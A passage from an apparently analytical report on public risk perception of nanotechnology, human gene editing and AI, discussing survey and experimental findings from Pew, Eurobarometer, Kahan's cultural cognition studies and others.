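Opinion also depended on what the technology was for. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) gave 375 lay people and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 nanotechnology applications, along with asbestos, mobile phones and genetically modified tomatoes. Participants rated the risks and benefits of each on five-point scales.

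Lay people thought all three comparison items were riskier than any nanotechnology application, and they rated asbestos the riskiest. Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007) reports that the nanotechnology applications lay people found riskiest were sunscreen, ammunition, food packaging and capsules that release medicine inside the body. Applications such as better skis, car paint and computer memory scored low on dread. The experts saw less risk than lay people in every application.

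The researchers plotted the applications on two dimensions, dread and distrust, whereas other psychometric studies used dread and unknown risk. On average, people saw more risk in applications they found more dreadful and in those for which they trusted government agencies less. Siegrist and colleagues also compared individual lay people and found that trust, perceived benefits and general attitudes to technology influenced how much risk a person saw. Among experts, confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of perceived risk.

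The descriptions given to participants may have created some of the worry the study measured. Simons and colleagues point out that participants read that nanoparticles might spread through the environment and enter the body, with largely unknown effects. Few people in the German interviews had thought of this unprompted. Still, other surveys also found that people were warier of products that came closer to the body, and that food was the main exception to their goodwill toward nanotechnology. In a 2007 American survey, only 7 percent would buy food enhanced with nanotechnology, while 29 percent would not and 62 percent wanted more information first. People were more willing to accept nanotechnology inside the body when it was used to heal them.

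Besley's review describes American surveys in which nanotechnology researchers were concerned about health and environmental effects, perhaps even more than the public was. The usual pattern of a frightened public and reassuring scientists therefore did not hold for every risk.

### Does balanced information bring people together?

People who had heard more about nanotechnology tended to like it more. In the 2006 survey, 81 percent of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this idea against their own theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit their values about how society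 should work.

They measured these values on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical people, who favour fixed differences of rank and role, to egalitarians. The second runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves without interference, to communitarians, who want society to meet everyone's basic needs. According to the theory, individualists resist claims that industry is dangerous because such claims justify restricting business, and hierarchical people resist them because they challenge those in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians accept the claims more readily because they blame industry for inequality and selfishness.

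The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants answered 30 questions about their values, and the researchers divided them at the middle of each scale.
2. All participants read a neutral description of nanotechnology. About 1,500 read nothing more.
3. About 350 also read one paragraph on benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and invisible spying devices.
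4. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

The table gives the average ratings. A different group read each version, so the last column compares the two groups and does not show whether anyone changed their mind.

| Participants | Description only | With risks and benefits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
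| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The extra information made no difference overall, but it moved people with opposing values in opposite directions. It did not make people who had known little about nanotechnology more favourable towards it. Kahan and colleagues also found that people familiar with nanotechnology worried less about many other things, including mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Learning about nanotechnology can't explain why they worried less about those things. It is more likely that people who worry little about risk, especially from technology, also tend to read about new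 inventions.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, calls these results "strong evidence" for the theory, which seems too generous. The gap between individualists and communitarians shifted by 0.27 points on a scale that spans three. The shift between hierarchical and egalitarian people was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, in a test that counted only the predicted direction. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so all four broad groups in the table still leaned slightly towards benefits after reading about the risks. The information divided people a little, but it did not produce opposing camps. Reading two paragraphs is also a weak test of what years of news coverage might do.

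People's responses also seem to depend on who delivers the information. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe a follow-up study in which fictional experts argued for or against regulating nanotechnology before developing it. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whatever position that expert took. Participants' views converged when they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides.

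In another experiment, some participants read about how nanotechnology could reduce alarming dangers, such as arsenic in drinking water or attacks with biological weapons. This made nanotechnology seem riskier to them. Kahan and Rejeski suggest that anxiety about these dangers carried over to the technology meant to prevent them. If so, advertising a technology as protection against a dreaded hazard can backfire.

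However, hearing about risks doesn't always reduce support. NC State reports that in a later survey about using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, people who already knew of nanotechnology became more supportive when they read about both risks and benefits. Support fell slightly among those who had never heard of it. Being open about risks may reassure people who already suspect that a technology has drawbacks.

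### Regulation and trust

In December 2006, the city of Berkeley, California, became the first American government to regulate nanotechnology. Its rule required facilities to report how they would handle nanoparticles safely. City officials initiated the rule. Kahan and colleagues report that the city's hazardous waste director began by asking, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" Officials had not heard of the technology until the University of California proposed a new laboratory.

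Ordinary people generally wanted oversight of nanotechnology but did not want to stop it. More than 90 percent of Germans in the 2007 survey agreed that "we should develop nanotechnology but keep an eye on the potential risks", though few people would disagree with such a mild statement. In the United States, *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005) examined what people thought after learning more about the technology. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) reports that participants welcomed the medical promise but worried about the lack of research on long-term effects, and wanted government and industry to be able to manage any risks. According to slides from the FRTR, a group of US agencies that clean up contaminated sites, they also often mentioned military uses, loss of privacy and a rush to market that regulators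 could not control.

Trust in regulators was moderate and varied by country. In Australia in 2008, 61 percent of respondents had at least some trust in government regulators as a source of information about nanotechnology's risks, compared with 88 percent for scientists. A quarter had no trust in business leaders or manufacturers. Germans trusted consumer organisations and scientists most, and had very little trust in government or corporate representatives.

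Siegrist and colleagues conclude that people would worry less if governments did more to earn their trust. That's plausible, but as with trust in AI, worry could instead reduce trust. In the 2006 American survey, trust in government had only a small link to perceived risk after controlling for feeling and other factors. Distrust of companies may also have been justified. When Siegrist's team asked companies that made or used nanomaterials whether they assessed the risks, 65 percent said they did not.

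Rules meant to inform people can also alarm them. In an experiment that Pidgeon and colleagues describe, Siegrist and Keller found that labels identifying nanotechnology in products made people see more risk and less benefit. Buyers may have taken the label as a warning, although it is still useful to someone who wants to avoid the product.

None of these surveys tested whether people who felt both hope and fear wanted stricter rules than people who felt only one. Group discussions offer a hint that some people felt both. Pidgeon and colleagues report that participants in several of them remained ambivalent even as they learned more. Their ambivalence was often about whether government and industry would act in the public interest, or whether anyone needed the products.

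### Why the backlash did not come

In 2009 Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but said better communication could prevent this. Two years later, Pidgeon and colleagues judged that the expected controversy had not arrived. They called nanotechnology a possible "attenuated hazard", one that society pays less attention to than its uncertainties might warrant.

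One explanation is that few people ever thought about nanotechnology. Friedman and Egolf tracked American and British news from 2000 to 2009 and found very little coverage of health and environmental risks, and far more articles praising the benefits. In 2006, 42 percent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology, and in 2009 the figure was still 37 percent. Cultural cognition is unlikely to divide people over a technology they rarely read about.

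There was also no accident to change this. Friedman and Egolf found no event large enough to attract sustained coverage, and nothing like the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Simons and colleagues thought that goodwill could collapse if news reports linked nanotechnology to people being hurt, especially if loose particles reminded the public of asbestos. This agrees with Slovic's finding that accidents matter most when they seem to reveal something about a poorly understood hazard. Without such an accident, the prediction by Simons and colleagues remains untested.

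Nanotechnology also reached people inside ordinary products, and by mid-2010 an American inventory listed more than 1,000 consumer goods whose makers said they used it. People who buy a stain-resistant shirt think of it as a better shirt rather than a new kind of science. Interviews in Britain and the United States suggest that people also relied on a general belief that new technology benefits society. But familiar products can't fully explain the public's calm, since people remained wary of nanotechnology in food, and the labelling experiment suggests that some buyers were calm because they didn't know what they were buying.

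Pidgeon and colleagues also note that campaign groups such as Greenpeace stayed engaged in the debate, unlike in the biotechnology debate, and that scientists themselves raised most of the risks reported in the press. These explanations overlap, because an accident or a campaign would have produced more coverage, and a single case can't show which factor mattered most. Low attention seems the best supported explanation, because researchers measured it directly and it helps explain why both the hopes and the fears stayed vague.

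No survey found so far measures public opinion since 2020. *Spontaneous Comparison of Nanotechnology and Controversial Objects among Laypersons, Scientists and Environmentalists* (Brunel, Launay and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 34 French participants between 2012 and 2014. The 13 lay people knew little about nanotechnology and expressed few judgments. Only five of them mentioned biotechnologies such as genetically modified organisms or cloning without prompting, compared with nine of the ten scientists. Those who worried that nanotechnology would become the next genetically modified food seem mostly to have been experts.

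## How has the public responded to gene editing?

Most people approve of using gene editing to treat disease but disapprove of using it to make healthy people smarter or stronger. Many feel both enthusiastic and worried about gene editing, whereas few people felt both about nanotechnology.

Gene editing changes the DNA inside living cells, often with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Somatic editing changes cells such as those in a patient's blood or liver, so it affects only that patient. Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, and later generations can inherit the changes. Because genetically modified crops met fierce opposition in Europe, some researchers wondered whether the public would reject gene editing too.

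### Treatment and enhancement

*U.S. attitudes on human genome editing* (Scheufele, Xenos and colleagues, 2017) used a survey of 1,600 American adults from the winter of 2016–17. The table gives the share who found gene editing acceptable for treating disease and for enhancement, meaning changes unrelated to disease.

| | Treatment | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the patient | 64% | 39% |
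| Passes to descendants | 65% | 26% |

Making the change heritable did not affect the acceptability of treatment, but it lowered the acceptability of enhancement by 13 points. Fifty-one percent of respondents called heritable enhancement unacceptable.

The survey also asked about support for treatment and enhancement in general, and tested respondents with nine factual questions about gene editing.

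| Respondents | Support treatment | Support enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 59% | 33% |
| Religion guides daily life little | 75% | 45% |
| Religion guides daily life a great deal | 50% | 28% |
| No factual questions right | 32% | 19% |
| Six or more right | 76% | 41% |

More knowledgeable people were far more supportive of using gene editing for treatment. Less knowledgeable people weren't necessarily hostile, since half of the least knowledgeable group neither supported nor opposed gene editing. On enhancement, the more knowledgeable groups were evenly split between supporters and opponents, so the main difference was that people who knew more were more likely to have taken a side.

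Highly religious and highly knowledgeable people disagreed about gene editing, but close to three-quarters of each group thought scientists should consult the public before applying it to humans. The highly religious group was much more doubtful that the scientific community could oversee itself.

*Public views on gene editing and its uses* (Gaskell, Bard and colleagues, 2017) tested how much the purpose of gene editing matters to people, using an experiment with 11,716 participants in the United States and ten European countries. Each participant read one of four short stories, chosen at random, in which someone decides to use gene editing. The editing either cured a disease or improved memory and learning, and the recipient was either an adult or an unborn child. Participants then rated on an 11-point scale whether they would make the same choice.

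Ratings were 4.3 points lower for enhancement than for treatment, and 1.5 points higher for adults than for unborn children. Purpose and recipient together explained 37 percent of the variance in individual answers, not averages. People in all 11 countries rated treatment higher than enhancement, by 3.3 to 5.2 points. But the study used only one or two stories for each purpose, so the gap might be smaller for a milder disease or a more appealing enhancement.

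Almost three-quarters of participants explained their answers. Of the comments on treating an adult, 75 percent were positive, compared with 60 percent for treating an unborn child, 26 percent for enhancing an adult and 11 percent for enhancing an unborn child. Fewer than 3 percent of participants mentioned genetically modified organisms, so the dispute over modified food doesn't seem to have shaped their views much. The lesson Gaskell and colleagues draw from that dispute is that the public judges gene editing by its uses, whereas European regulators had struggled over whether to regulate genetic modification as a technique or to regulate its uses.

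### Worry and enthusiasm about editing babies

In 2016 Pew Research Center asked people separately how worried and how enthusiastic they were about editing embryos to give healthy babies a much lower lifetime risk of serious disease. According to its report *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities*, 68 percent were very or somewhat worried, 49 percent were very or somewhat enthusiastic, and three in ten were both. Pew has not separated the two feelings in its best-known question about AI.

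| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 30% | 19% |
| Not enthusiastic | 38% | 13% (including anyone who didn't answer) |

Worry and enthusiasm about gene editing were only weakly opposed. Sixty-eight percent of people were worried and 49 percent were enthusiastic. If the two feelings were unrelated, 33 percent of people would have had both, and about 30 percent did. About 61 percent of enthusiastic people were worried, compared with 75 percent of everyone else. This is close to the result of the Verge poll about AI, in which excitement and anxiety were unrelated.

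Forty percent of people did not know whether this use of gene editing was morally acceptable, and the rest were almost evenly divided. Forty-eight percent would want it for their own baby, but 59 percent of parents with children under 18 would not. Parents may be more cautious because they can picture a particular child, though they also differ from other adults in age and other ways.

Opinions were clearer when Pew asked about specific purposes. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reports a survey of 2,537 Americans from spring 2018. The table shows how many thought each use of gene editing was appropriate and how many thought it took medical technology too far.

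| Purpose or condition | Appropriate | Too far |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 72% | 27% |
| Reduce the risk of serious disease later in life | 60% | 38% |
| Make the baby more intelligent | 19% | 80% |
| Any development that requires testing on human embryos | 33% | 65% |

The last row is awkward for supporters of treatment, because experts expect that developing these treatments will involve testing on embryos. Since 72 percent of respondents approved of treating a baby's disease and 65 percent thought embryo testing went too far, at least 37 percent held both views. The gap between the least and most religious respondents was widest on embryo testing, which was acceptable to 55 percent of the least religious and 11 percent of the most religious.

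### How much of the unease is dread?

Slovic's map from the 1980s placed DNA technology high on both dread and unknown risk. None of the surveys above used the psychometric scales, so we can only infer where heritable editing would fall today. It has several features of a dreaded hazard. The child can't consent, the change is permanent, and future generations inherit it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that experts concluded edits would be difficult to remove once they entered the human population. Heritable editing fits the "catastrophic" part of dread less well, because a faulty edit would at first harm one child, and any spread through the population would take generations.

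People react to these features when pollsters point them out. In Pew's 2016 survey, 49 percent said gene editing would be less acceptable if it changed the genetic makeup of the whole population, and 37 percent said the same if its effects were permanent and irreversible. Yet Scheufele and colleagues found that people considered heritable treatment just as acceptable as treatment that affects only the patient. If people dreaded heritability itself, it should have reduced support for both treatment and enhancement. Perhaps they think descendants would be lucky to inherit a cure but would have to live with someone else's choice if they inherited an enhancement.

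Dread also doesn't explain many of the moral objections. In 2016 Pew asked people who considered gene editing morally unacceptable to explain why. Thirty-four percent said it would alter God's plan, and 26 percent said it went against nature or crossed a line. Only 9 percent mentioned that someone might abuse the technology, and 8 percent mentioned unintended consequences.

The most recent American survey suggests that such objections are common. *U.S. public attitudes on human gene editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,517 adults from October 2025. Forty-five percent agreed that editing the germline is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", while 32 percent disagreed. Trials that prove a treatment safe might reassure someone who fears side effects, but they don't address the belief that people have no right to alter an embryo. Sjöberg's idea of "tampering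 with nature" probably describes this objection better than any of the nine psychometric characteristics.

Still, people prefer treatment to enhancement for practical as well as moral reasons. A common objection to enhancement in the 11-country experiment was that nobody needs it. Someone weighing risks against benefits would also prefer treatment, since editing a healthy embryo carries similar risks for a smaller benefit.

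### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, twins whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. Many scientists objected that there were already effective ways to prevent infection, according to *Most Americans support gene editing to protect babies, poll finds* (Neergaard, 2018).

There is little sign that this event had a lasting effect on public opinion in the United States. Slovic's research on accidents might have led us to expect a large change because the event, though it involved very few people, suggested that nobody was in control of a poorly understood technology. For *Human Genetic Engineering* (2018), AP-NORC polled 1,067 adults a month after the announcement. About seven in ten favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal disease, and about seven in ten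 opposed editing them to change abilities such as intelligence. Pew's results from the spring were similar, although the wording differed. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 48 percent said they would want gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of disease, the same share as in 2016.

The clearest evidence of a change comes from Japan. Watanabe, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology*, surveyed people repeatedly from 2016 to 2019. Most continued to accept gene editing for medical purposes, but more people came to reject its use in fertilised human eggs, especially in 2019. The timing suggests that news of the twins was responsible, though the surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news. If so, people reacted against the use that had caused the scandal rather than against gene editing as a whole.

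Chinese opinion remained favourable to treatment. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes the public as generally supportive before the announcement. *Making sense of it all* reports a 2019 Sun Yat-sen University survey in which more than 60 percent still supported gene editing to treat adults and children, while nearly 70 percent did not support non-medical uses. More than 60 percent also wanted the government to fund gene editing.

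Online reactions varied by platform. *The Public Perception of the #GeneEditedBabies Event Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* found a backlash on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, but a substantial share of supportive posts on Reddit and YouTube. People who post about a scandal aren't a representative sample of the public, so these results can't show how public opinion changed.

The authorities reacted more strongly than the American public did. China charged He with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In 2021 China also made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. The main American restriction predates the scandal, so public alarm over the twins can't have caused it. Since late 2015 Congress has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from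 reviewing trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Americans' distrust of scientists and companies may matter more for regulation than their views on treatment. In the AP-NORC poll, 52 percent thought unethical use of gene editing was very likely, and 48 percent opposed federal funding for tests on embryos, while 26 percent favoured it. Jaron Keener, a museum worker whose mother has the chronic disease lupus, told Neergaard that he supported editing embryos to prevent incurable diseases. But he opposed government funding for the research because he feared it would lead to designer babies. He said he would accept funding if there were a way to narrow the research.

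### New treatments and embryo-editing companies

Since then, gene editing has become an accepted treatment for some patients. Undark reports that in 2023 the sickle cell therapy Casgevy became the first CRISPR-based treatment approved in the United States. Doctors in Philadelphia later treated a baby boy who was born in 2024 with a rare and potentially fatal metabolic disorder. They designed the therapy for him alone, and it corrected a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. But as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out, patients who receive such treatments can still pass the disease to their children. Embryo editing might prevent this.

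Several companies now want to edit embryos. NPR (2025) reported in August that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had founded the first company to announce such plans publicly. The company, later named Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie then started Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on cells in New York and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another company, Preventive, says it is still doing preclinical research. USC's *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has been looking for locations abroad where the rules may be looser, including the United Arab Emirates.

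The companies talk mostly about preventing disease, the purpose the public accepts. But few couples need embryo editing for that. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biotechnology entrepreneur Max Berry argued that germline editing is therefore useful only for enhancement. If he is right about demand, the companies will have a commercial reason to move toward enhancement, which most people reject.

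Renner and colleagues ran their survey after the Philadelphia treatment and Tie's announcement. Sixty percent of respondents thought human gene editing would be at least somewhat beneficial for society, and 86 percent thought it would be at least somewhat risky. At least 46 percent therefore expected both benefit and risk, which is about three-quarters of those who expected a benefit.

The researchers call many respondents ambivalent, but this group includes people who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to moral questions, some of whom may be indifferent. The survey also didn't separate treatment from enhancement. Respondents read in the introduction that germline editing can be used for both, so some may have been thinking of sick children and others of designer babies.

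Different groups' answers partly fit the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see more benefit in a technology will see less risk. Republicans saw less benefit and more risk than Democrats. But people with a high regard for science were twice as likely as those with a moderate regard to call gene editing mostly or very beneficial (32 versus 16 percent), and about equally likely to call it mostly or very risky (48 versus 46 percent).

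Respondents generally did not want to leave decisions to politicians. Sixty-one percent considered it very or extremely important to involve university scientists in developing the technology. Fifty percent said the same about citizens, 46 percent about a government bioethics commission, and only 20 percent about elected officials. People may therefore want oversight of gene editing but doubt that legislators should provide it.

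### Do supporters of treatment still want limits?

Most people who approve of editing babies' genes to treat disease reject doing so to raise intelligence. In Pew's 2018 survey, 72 percent accepted treatment and 80 percent said that raising intelligence went too far. At least 52 percent therefore held both views, which is more than seven in ten of those who accepted treatment. Respondents also expected misuse. Eighty-six percent thought it very or fairly likely that some people would use gene editing in morally unacceptable ways even if others used it appropriately, and this group included at least four-fifths of those who accepted treatment.

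The pattern extends beyond people with religious objections or little knowledge of science. Among Americans with high science knowledge, 86 percent accepted treatment but only 24 percent accepted editing for intelligence. Therefore, at least 72 percent of those who accepted treatment (62 of 86) did not accept editing for intelligence.

People can accept a treatment without being enthusiastic about it, and no survey found so far reports enthusiastic people's views on enhancement separately. Combining two Pew surveys gives a rough estimate. If 49 percent of Americans were still enthusiastic in 2018 about using gene editing to reduce babies' risk of disease, then at least 29 percent of all Americans, or about three-fifths of the enthusiastic group, were enthusiastic about that use but opposed to raising babies' intelligence.

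These surveys also mostly asked which uses of gene editing are acceptable, and seldom which should be illegal. Someone can think a use goes too far without wanting to ban it. But the results show why a single question about regulating gene editing could mislead. A person who wants doctors to be free to cure a child but wants enhancement strictly banned might answer either way.

People may also relax their limits when they face a choice themselves. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study of embryo screening, in which parents choose among embryos without changing their DNA. People preferred screening for disease to screening for traits such as intelligence when asked in general terms. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.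 They may see avoiding low intelligence more as preventing a disability than as enhancement, so they might still refuse to edit a healthy embryo to make a child smarter than average.

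## How do the three technologies compare when judged side by side?

Europeans expect less good from AI than from nanotechnology or biotechnology. Americans have rated some uses of AI above gene editing and others below it. Americans want strict testing for gene editing nearly as much as for driverless cars, so AI is not unusual in making people want safeguards.

These findings come from surveys that covered several technologies at once. Comparing an AI poll from one year with a nanotechnology poll from another mixes differences between the technologies with differences in wording, date and sample. A joint survey avoids much of this problem, though it usually has room for only a few questions on each technology.

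### Six technologies in one American survey

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a survey of 10,260 American adults from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT launched. The survey covered three uses of AI and three ways of enhancing people: chips in the brain that speed up thinking, gene editing that greatly lowers a baby's risk of serious disease, and robotic exoskeletons that help manual workers lift heavy things. The table shows how many people thought widespread use of each would be good or bad for society.

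| Technology | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Algorithms that find false information on social media | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| Exoskeletons with built-in AI | 33% | 24% | 42% |
| Gene editing to reduce a baby's disease risk | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% | 29% |
| Brain chips for faster thinking | 13% | 56% | About 31% |

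Facial recognition and driverless cars both depend on AI, yet Americans' opinions of the two differed more from each other than from their opinion of gene editing. Americans therefore seem to have judged AI by its uses, much as they do gene editing. Pew didn't ask about nanotechnology separately. It describes the three enhancements as products of AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields coming together, so opinions of them can't show how people would rank the individual fields.

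In the same 2021 survey, 45 percent of Americans were equally excited and concerned about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* shows that far fewer gave that answer when asked about particular uses (16 to 27 percent, depending on the use). A majority (57 percent) were excited about AI that does household chores, but only 9 percent about AI that makes important life decisions for people. On medical diagnosis, 40 percent were excited and 35 percent concerned.

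Some of the mixed feelings about "AI" may therefore come from people thinking of several uses at once and liking only some of them. But the questions about particular uses let people say they were "somewhat" excited or concerned, which probably drew some of them away from the middle answer.

Pew also asked people to explain their feelings in their own words. Among those who were more excited than concerned, 31 percent said AI could make life and society better, and 13 percent mentioned saving time. Only 6 percent said AI was interesting and exciting, the answer closest to fascination. The excited group made up 18 percent of the public, so that is about 1 percent of all adults. Among those who were more concerned, 19 percent mentioned job losses, 16 percent mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 8 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, mentioned AI becoming too powerful. Pew asked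 for the main reason, so other people may have been fascinated by AI, or afraid of losing control of it, without saying so.

### Who wants higher testing standards?

Pew asked whether existing safety standards were enough for the four technologies still in development, or whether testing should meet a higher standard.

| Technology | Existing standards are those for | Want higher standards | Call the technology a bad idea |
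|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Passenger cars | 87% | 44% |
| Brain chips | Medical devices | 83% | 56% |
| Gene editing of babies | Medical treatments | 80% | 30% |
| Exoskeletons | Workplace equipment | 72% | 24% |

The demand for higher standards varied much less than opposition did. For gene editing, 80 percent of respondents wanted higher standards and 30 percent called the technology a bad idea, so at least half wanted higher standards without calling it a bad idea. For driverless cars, 26 percent supported the technology and only 13 percent didn't want higher standards, so at least half of the supporters must have wanted them.

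The small differences between the four technologies mean little, because each question used a different starting point. New medical treatments already go through years of clinical trials, so someone who wants gene editing to meet an even higher standard may be asking for more caution than someone who wants exoskeletons to be safer than a forklift truck.

People were more divided when the question mentioned the government. Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating each technology or not far enough. Most Republicans chose "too far" and most Democrats chose "not far enough." For exoskeletons, 67 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats chose "too far." On gene editing, Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby’s genes* (2022) reports that the public as a whole was roughly evenly split. If about half worried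 more about excessive regulation and 80 percent wanted tougher testing, then at least three in ten Americans held both views. A pollster who asked only about "government regulation" would count these people as opponents of safeguards.

The survey is also five years old. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans had become much more concerned than excited about AI, so the three AI uses might get worse ratings today. The results for gene editing may also be outdated, since doctors have begun using it to treat patients.

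### What Europeans expect from each technology

The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer surveys cover all three technologies in a single question, which asks whether new technology in each area will have a positive, negative or no effect on "our way of life" over the next 20 years. Eurobarometer's *What Europeans think about science and technology* summarises the April and May 2021 survey of 26,827 people in the EU. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) covers the September and October 2024 repeat, which surveyed 34,207 people in the EU and eight other countries. The table gives the share of EU citizens who expected a positive effect.

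| Technology | 2021 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication technology | 82% | 79% | −3 |
| Vaccines and fighting infectious disease | 86% | 77% | −9 |
| Nanotechnology | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 70% | 67% | −3 |
| Space exploration | 69% | 65% | −4 |
| Nuclear energy | 46% | 56% | +10 |
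| Artificial intelligence | 61% | 55% | −6 |

AI came last in 2024, just behind nuclear energy, though it had led nuclear energy by 15 points three years earlier. Its gap with nanotechnology grew from 12 points to 21. Still, most Europeans expected AI to do good, and Romania was the only EU country where more people expected harm than good (48 against 40 percent).

Seventy-nine percent of Europeans expected good from information and communication technology, so their dislike of AI doesn't seem to come from its being digital. *Cognitive Structures in the Perception of Modern Technologies* (Daamen, 1990) compared eight areas of technology using two surveys and found that people judged automation, computers and communication technology in similar ways, while modern reproductive technologies formed a separate group. People may once have judged AI much as they judged computers, but Europeans now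 expect much less good from it than from information technology in general.

The changes since 2021 are harder to interpret because the way people took part in the survey also changed. During the pandemic, respondents in some countries answered online. By 2024 the method had changed completely in ten EU countries and partly in five more. Those ten include the countries with the largest falls for nanotechnology (Lithuania, Portugal, Estonia and Latvia) and for AI (Luxembourg, Latvia and Ireland). At least some of the change in those countries is probably due to the method.

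But a change of method should affect answers about nanotechnology and AI in roughly the same way, because the same question covers both. The difference between the two trends is therefore more reliable than either trend alone. AI lost nine points relative to nanotechnology and 16 relative to nuclear energy.

The names of the technologies also matter. In the EU, 73 percent of people expected good from "brain and cognitive enhancement", while only 13 percent of Americans thought brain chips for faster thinking would be a good idea. Europeans may be more open to the idea, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "Enhancement" sounds pleasant and may suggest help for people with dementia, whereas a chip implant sounds like surgery. "Nanotechnology" may benefit from a similar vagueness, and "biotechnology and genetic engineering" covers everything from insulin production to designer babies.

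### AI is not the least popular technology everywhere

If the technologies' features determined people's opinions of them, the ranking should be similar across countries. The next table shows the 2024 results for six countries.

| Country | Nanotechnology | Biotechnology and genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Portugal | 80% | 78% | 68% |
| Austria | 68% | 43% | 45% |
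| Kosovo | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 61% | 55% | 42% |
| Romania | 54% | 49% | 40% |

People in Kosovo had similarly positive expectations of all three technologies, and people in Türkiye were slightly more positive about AI than about biotechnology. Austrians were about equally wary of AI and biotechnology, and 67 percent expected nuclear energy to have a negative effect. National history seems to matter, since Austria has long opposed both nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

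General attitudes to technology matter too. Romanians were among the least positive people in the EU about every technology in the list, while the Portuguese were well above average on all three in this table. In a poll about AI alone, some of this general optimism or pessimism would have looked like a view about AI. Comparing technologies within each country avoids this problem and shows that AI's disadvantage varies between countries.

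The Eurobarometer surveys are less useful for comparing demand for rules, because their questions on regulation covered science and technology as a whole. In 2024, 54 percent of EU citizens wanted the government to regulate science and technology tightly, four points more than in 2021, and 44 percent thought they should operate freely in the marketplace. Expectations of AI fell over the same period, but so did expectations of vaccines, space exploration and biotechnology.

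### Risk, value and the demand for public debate

Few researchers have asked the same people about both the risks of many technologies and the need to discuss them publicly. *Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024) describes a method for doing this, in which people quickly rate many technologies on a few single-question scales. Researchers can then compare the technologies' average ratings, as in the psychometric paradigm, and also compare the people who gave them.

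Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University used this approach in a small 2024 study, in which 120 people rated 20 technologies on risk, value, familiarity and the need for public debate. Risk and value shared 89 percent of their variance, a correlation of about −.94. How risky people thought a technology was almost exactly predicted how good or bad they thought it was overall.

The affect heuristic predicts a strong relationship like this one, but much of the relationship's strength comes from averaging, as with the hazard maps. The relationship was weaker among the 71 statements about AI in the larger German survey, where the published correlations imply that risk and value shared about 64 percent of their variance. People may find it easier to accept a risk for the sake of a benefit when they think about a specific use than when they judge a whole technology by its name.

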